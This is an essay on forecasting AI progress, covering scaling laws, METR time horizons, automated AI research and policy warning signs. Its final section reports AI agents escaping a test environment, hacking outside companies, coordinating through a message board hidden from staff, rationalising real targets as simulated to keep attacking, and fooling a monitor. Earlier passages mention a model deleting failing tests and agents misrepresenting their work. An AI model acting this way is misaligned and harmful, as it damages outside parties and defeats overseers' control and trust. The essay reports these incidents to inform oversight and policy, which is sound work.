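In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and several colleagues published scaling laws for language models. They had trained models of many sizes and found that the average error in predicting text fell along a simple curve as compute grew:

error ∝ compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

Each tenfold increase in compute cut language models' error by about 11%, and this held over a more than millionfold range of compute. Later in 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and its error was close to what this trend predicted.

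GPT-3's skills were much harder to foresee. A version with 13 billion weights got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, while the full model, with 175 billion, hardly ever made a mistake. The smooth curve supports the forecast of gradual progress, but a developer could not have used it to predict that the full model would add reliably.

In 2022 and 2023 researchers argued over whether skills appear suddenly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and called these abilities "emergent". Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that the apparent jumps were often produced by the scoring method. For example, if a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will score 0.6<sup>5</sup>,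 or about 8%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95% it will score 77%. With credit for each correct digit, the score would rise more gradually, from 60% to 80% to 95%. Finer scoring can therefore sometimes help forecasters predict a skill, but they have to know in advance which skill to measure. The all-or-nothing score also matters in practice, since a cyberattack usually fails if one essential step is wrong.

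### METR's time horizon

Since 2025 the most closely watched measurement has been the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI on the same tasks, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>k</sup>)

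Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the AI's time horizon, and k sets how steeply the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. If k is 1, an AI with a one-hour horizon should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are, and AIs usually finish them several times faster than people do. It also averages very uneven results. For example, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

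When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 it was 89. Some of that change came from the new tasks, since GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% when METR switched to the larger set.

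The first four rows below use the January figures. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
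| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of twelve hours put it about three months ahead of the trend, which is a tiny lead by AI Impacts' standard. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon Cotra puts at about five hours. Going from five hours to twelve takes 1.26 doublings, or more than five months at 131 days per doubling. But the interval around the twelve-hour estimate is so wide that Opus 4.6 could have been two months behind the trend (if its true horizon was 5.3 hours) or more than thirteen months ahead of it (if it was 66).

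METR's tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart. METR (2026) reported in March that its results increasingly depended on the choice of statistical method, and that fixing one mistake had lowered recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20%. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added much longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports METR's main findings that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the illustrative rise from 8 hours to 512 in the earlier table would take less than 22 months. The horizon passed 8 hours around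 the beginning of 2026.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, that could still affect the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

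Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that easier stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so the horizon probably exaggerates their progress in those years. The easier stretch cannot explain why the horizon kept growing so fast afterwards.

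Larger training runs did not produce an obvious jump. By August 2025 developers had completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's and had greatly increased reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress that year was somewhat faster than before but included no very large jumps. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, still described the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". People who forecast continuous progress expected this pattern at this stage, but it is weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research.

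### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Epoch can therefore compare an old AI with a new one even if nobody has run both on the same test. The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences and rates of change are meaningful.

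Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

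The trend line has held up well. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored about 137 in September 2024. At 14 points a year, the best score would reach 165 in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that month's new leader a score of 166, which is ahead of the line by less than a month of progress.

A change of slope can make a forecast as wrong as a jump can. A forecast that extended the old trend from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, a gap equal to two years of progress at the old rate. Unlike the error from a jump, this one built up slowly, so anyone who checked the forecast each year could have corrected it. A government that set a timetable in early 2024 and did not revisit it would have had much less time than it expected.

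Epoch AI considers the index's scores from before 2023 highly uncertain, so the earlier slope is less reliable than the later one. The benchmarks also lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's horizon also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024 according to Epoch AI, but models were then crossing the range of tasks that Fithian found unusually easy. The index is better evidence of a real acceleration than METR's horizon because it does not use human completion times.

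Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first made available to selected organisations in April 2026, is probably the best recent candidate for a jump in capability. In an assessment of Anthropic's models, METR argued against explaining the results by a jump alone. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph without its trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*, and suspected a substantial jump with Mythos followed by a moderately steeper slope. METR could not publish much of the data, and the graph shows so few models that both readings fit it.

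### Mathematics, from sums to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has the longest record, because researchers have tested language models on it since GPT-3 and the answers are easy to mark.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 is almost perfect at two-digit addition but gets fewer than 10% of five-digit sums right |
| March 2021 | The best models solve about 7% of MATH, a set of school competition problems |
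| June 2022 | Google's Minerva solves 50% of MATH |
| July 2024 | Two Google DeepMind systems reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on a problem |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 solves about 95% of MATH |
| July 2025 | Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal standard within the contestants' time limit |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems |
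| November 2026 | AI helps prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 |

AI passed through the range of human ability in mathematics in a few years. On the MATH benchmark, a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. AI passed the student's score in 2022 and the medallist's in 2024. In 2026, it helped settle a problem that had been open for 167 years. This fits the view that people get a few years with AI of roughly human ability, rather than the sentence in MIRI's essay that Greenblatt disputed.

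Some of these results look sudden because they are reported as the percentage of problems solved. When Epoch AI published FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best models could solve only about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98%. If ability had grown steadily over that time and scores followed the kind of curve that Epoch's index uses, the rise from 10% to 90% would have taken about nine of the fourteen months. The test would have seemed far too hard before those nine months and been too easy to distinguish between models after them.

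The Riemann hypothesis is harder to fit on a trend. Olympiad contestants get an average of 90 minutes per problem. If AI's time horizon in mathematics was 90 minutes in July 2025 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 33 hours by November 2026. Mathematicians have spent far longer than that on the Riemann hypothesis, so by this measure the proof is far above the trend.

But a time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, and a famous proof needs to succeed only once. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a certain problem, and a company makes 5,000 independent attempts:

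chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 99%

A computer can check a formal proof, so a developer whose model makes many attempts at one can tell which attempt worked. Developers can also try many open problems, and the public hears mostly about the ones they solve. Steady progress in models' typical ability can therefore produce startling individual results well before models can reliably match them.

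On most measures of ability, the advance in mathematics followed a fast trend, but its effect on one old problem was a jump. The many precursors included the olympiad medals and the help with long-open problems that OpenAI reported in September 2026. Someone who took the gold medals as the sign would have had sixteen months' warning. The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities. If an AI can easily attempt something thousands of times and see at once whether it has worked, as with finding flaws in software, the first success may come long before a 50% horizon would suggest. Being able to retry would be less help to an AI that had only one chance to escape unnoticed.

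### Work that is hard to mark

Progress looks much less impressive on tasks that call for judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's account, reports that METR staff scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models had been "clearly below the bar" a year before. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving.

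Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a similar gap that Epoch AI found when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

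A single score per model hides this unevenness, which appears even within technical subjects. Lee reports that the original GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math part of Epoch's index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) argues that the popular trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google on their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the models' time horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's tasks and Epoch's index were about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the trends implied.

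The comparison is not entirely fair, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while employees' requests may leave out essential information or even be impossible. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would limit growth in the measured horizon. But METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, and OpenAI itself reported the same kind of gap.

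If AI's performance on real work keeps lagging behind its test results, governments will have more warning than the steepest trends suggest, because AI would reach dangerous levels on tests before it reached them in practice. But governments could also be too reassured by the lag. A model that cannot design a useful evaluation may still be able to break into a computer network, because success at that task is unambiguous. And if poor judgement is the last thing holding AI back in many jobs, a modest improvement in judgement could suddenly make much of its existing skill usable. None of these measurements can show how close AI is to that point.

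### Economic output

Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one year. There is no sign yet of the four-year doubling, which would require growth of 19% a year. Output is still growing by about 3% a year.

AI companies' sales are growing far faster. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of frontier AI companies at around $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. That was less than 0.02% of a world economy of roughly $117 trillion. Their investment is more visible. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did together.

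The AI Futures Project points out that revenue growing at this pace would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It regards this as weak evidence, because sales in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The extrapolation is still useful for seeing how Christiano's test might play out. Suppose that AI revenue kept growing 4.1-fold a year, that every dollar of it added a dollar to world output, and that everything else grew by 3%:

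| End of year | AI revenue | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.02 trillion | 0.02% |
| 2027 | $0.3 trillion | 0.3% |
| 2029 | $5.7 trillion | 4% |
| 2031 | $95 trillion | 40% |

In this example, world output would complete its first four-year doubling in early 2032 and its first one-year doubling about seven months later. Christiano's prediction would come true, but people would have only seven months between the two doublings to act on the warning. Economists would see faster growth before 2032, but probably not until around 2029. Normal growth in 2026 therefore fits both this smooth path and what Yudkowsky would expect before a sudden catastrophe.

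## Whether automated AI research could make smooth progress sudden

People did most of the research behind the smooth trends of the last few years. AI companies now want AI to do it. If it does, each advance could speed up the next, as I. J. Good argued in 1965. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues examined the form of this feedback they consider most urgent, in which AI improves AI software using the chips a company already has. A better model can start work on its successor almost at once, whereas a better chip takes years to design and manufacture.

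The loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model that can do some AI research, and runs many copies of it.
2. The copies find better algorithms, training data or training methods.
3. The developer uses these to build a model that is more capable, cheaper to run or both.
4. The new model replaces the old one in step 1, so the company has a larger or better research workforce without hiring anyone.

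Automated researchers could far outnumber the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours. If that counts as a researcher's day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. Because these AI researchers would share one company's chips, they would not make progress thousands of times faster, but people disagree about how much they would speed it up.

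### When the loop speeds up

More researchers make faster progress, but each discovery uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. A standard model from the economics of innovation combines the two effects:

rate of improvement = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) sets how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so it rises over time if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues express this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

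r = λ ÷ β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. The values come from Ho and Whitfill, who studied the history of three branches of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the branches are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before.

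The first doubling takes four and a half months, about as long as better software has recently taken to halve the compute needed for training. The fifth takes about six weeks and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, nearly a year and a half after full automation, AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as now, making a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks. The speedup is gradual throughout, with each doubling only somewhat quicker than the last.

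The inputs are uncertain, though. In two of the three branches, the 90% range for r extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other. If r were 0.7 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 23% longer than the last. The average for λ is also surprisingly high. It is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though they duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

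Estimates of r based on the historical record could be too high or too low. Companies' computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and including them would raise r.

### What could slow it

The calculation allows for diminishing returns but leaves out three other things that slow progress: limited compute and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and processes that take a fixed time.

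Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Companies can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, but some improvements, including the transformer, help mainly at large scale. The supply of internet text is another constraint because it will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. But models can generate their own practice material where a computer can check the answers, as it can for much of AI research.

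Tasks that are hard to automate limit how much AI can speed up research. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an explosion is still possible if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

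Training runs are the most important slow process and can take three months or more. Developers could reduce this delay by repeatedly improving one model in post-training, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much either would help. Chan and colleagues judged that AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, though the newest systems were probably getting close.

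### Ord's limit on runaway growth

If the doublings in that calculation kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many of them would fit into less than nineteen months. A curve that heads towards infinity at a fixed date has what mathematicians call a singularity, or vertical asymptote. Nobody expects AI to become infinitely good, so the model must fail at some point. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out what a singularity would require. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the usual equation, in which k is a constant:

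dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

This r is a different quantity from the one above. Ord uses r for the exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ ÷ β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 2.

In this equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation, and gives a counterexample:

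dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches about 7 after one year, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at all times. AI research might follow such a path if AI researchers each became slightly more productive as their number grew.

When improvement is continuous, only a narrow range of equations produces a singularity. But real improvement comes in rounds, and Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. A singularity then requires infinitely many rounds in a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If it stops shrinking, no amount of improvement per round can produce a singularity.

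An old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If the doubling times keep halving, there is a singularity after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the acceleration ends with the fourth doubling. Computers then get 16 times faster every year, which is extremely fast but only exponential. Ord thinks a minimum time like this is very likely, and expects growth to level off eventually as AI approaches other limits.

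A minimum generation time rules out the vertical line, but it can also make progress less smooth. Suppose a company is making progress ten times as fast as today but still needs three months to train each new model. Each model would then be two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, ahead of the last. That is more than twice the jump that halved the warning time in the earlier table. Ord warns that such jumps could leave society no opportunity to learn from AIs of intermediate strength. Frequent smaller updates between training runs would make the jumps smaller, if developers made them.

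Ord does not find the absence of a singularity reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### What the companies report

AI already does much of the work in AI research and development. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

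OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation used AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, partly because they had much more computing power. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

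These figures measure activity, and a company can produce far more code without making faster progress. OpenAI itself expects its overall progress to speed up less than this activity. As AI takes over more tasks, the ones it does worst will take up more of researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. Computing power may also become a tighter limit.

AI's record on individual research tasks is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem, and sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. One automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat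 on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in. These failures are decent evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers, but weak evidence about how much it speeds up researchers who choose the direction themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a real acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

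The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

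Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation, so anyone relying on public trends would have noticed the change in pace later than Anthropic's own staff.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's result that AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half of the growth and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate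 of discovery with no extra chips requires labour to speed up ninefold.

Allowing for uncertainty and for easy ideas running out sooner, Cotra suggests that researchers may be working about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of about 12. Such reports are weak evidence, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough to double progress.

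Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, the frictions are strong. Raising the overall pace from twice to four times its old level would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast as they used to, and labour to speed up 49-fold, compared with ninefold for the first doubling. Better AI might provide that speed-up, especially if it also got more out of each experiment.

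### From research data to a takeoff length

The AI Futures Project has built a model that turns estimates like these into a forecast. It divides the future into three stages:

1. AI becomes able to replace a leading company's entire programming staff.
2. AI comes to match the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and people are no longer needed for AI research.
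3. Fully automated research continues until it produces superintelligence or runs out of steam.

The takeoff length is the combined length of the second and third stages. For the first stage, the project originally extrapolated METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to track how much AI speeds up programmers, and assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo estimated the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the speed-up at full automation at 20. The speed-up minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months.

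Faster programming helps less and less after that, because a company has only so many chips on which to run experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The model combines three estimates: how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Together they determine whether each doubling of AI's contribution to the pace of research takes more or less time than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeoff needs five doublings and the first takes six months:

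| Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 17 months |
| The same | 30 months |
| 20% longer | 45 months |

The last row uses the model's median value from December 2025, when the AI Futures Project considered improvements in taste alone. Doublings got shorter in 38% of its simulations, and by at least 30% in 17% of them. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which speeds up the takeoff. With Lifland's settings, it gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow automated programming within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

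Many of the inputs are guesses, and new data change the results substantially. In August the project added the time needed to retrain models, which is similar to Ord's generation time. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in its results. Then, because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the second stage would end in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

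### Whether the onset would give usable warning

A faster pace of AI research might itself be the danger sign that governments need. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because that depends on how the feedback loop behaves afterwards. But a government deciding whether to act mostly needs to know whether the next year or two will bring more change than it can handle, and a doubling of the pace is useful evidence about that.

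Anthropic's safety policy gives one such sign, counting progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought the company had already met it.

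The central estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurements could not settle whether anyone had crossed this threshold. A conditional pause tied to it would have begun with an argument over that question. Almost four months also passed between mid-July and METR's publications, about as long as the time horizon now takes to double. The same delay would matter far more later in an explosion, because four months near the end of Chan and colleagues' seventeen-month calculation would cover more than four doublings.

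Seventeen months is also less than half the time the EU took to pass its AI Act. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. They propose that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would improve estimates of r. Ord would also have companies report generation times. Independent inspectors could test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

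Governments could control the pace by making further automation conditional on adequate safeguards or by limiting how much capability may rise in a given period. They could also prepare to pause particular research workloads, require companies to run risky systems on isolated networks, and develop ways to verify an international agreement. In case an explosion happens anyway, Chan and colleagues suggest emergency plans, legal limits on governments' own use of AI, and stronger defences against misuse. They acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

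A pause on particular workloads may achieve less than it appears to. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research systems, and the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also cover how companies use the computing power a restriction frees.

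## Warning signs in 2025 and 2026, and what they led to

OpenAI had restricted Astra after two alarming discoveries that summer: other OpenAI models had broken into another company's computers, and Astra appeared to be even better at hacking. People who want to wait for clearer warning signs are waiting for discoveries like these, so the months since are a test of whether such signs come early enough and whether people act on them.

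The warning signs in 2025 were milder than those in 2026. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons, and another of its models cheated by deleting tests that its code failed. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, caused problems for people outside the AI companies.

### Agents in other companies' systems

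On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The agents had been working together for months, leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

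Other developers soon reported incidents too. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the Office of Rep. Lieu's website. In September, The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google's model had hacked three companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists them among that summer's surprises.

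A sceptic could blame the people running the tests. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, an outside testing company had left an internet connection open by mistake, and Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it described its incidents as closer to operational failures.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second, unreleased model had originally stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company and treated the attack as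 allowed.

Anthropic also found limits to the misbehaviour. The models stuck to the task they had been given, hid nothing and, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not work with other agents.

These incidents fit the gradualists' forecast fairly well. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness before, such as when an earlier Mythos model searched for users' login details, and the worse behaviour appeared in systems that people could still switch off. But the milder cases did not lead Anthropic to expect the serious ones, and it admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Yudkowsky predicts that safety methods will fail through this kind of oversight, with careful researchers foreseeing most changes but not all.

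Anthropic could then test for the problem it had missed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. People who favour waiting hope that developers will learn from failures they survive, as Anthropic was doing here. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real setting. It also found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

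Developers were sometimes slow to notice what had happened. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week later, according to Fortune (2026), and concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic discovered in August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January, having missed the case in a first search of about 141,000 records. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon more than triples in half a year, so a delay as long as Anthropic's could use up much of the warning time.

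### OpenAI reaches its critical threshold

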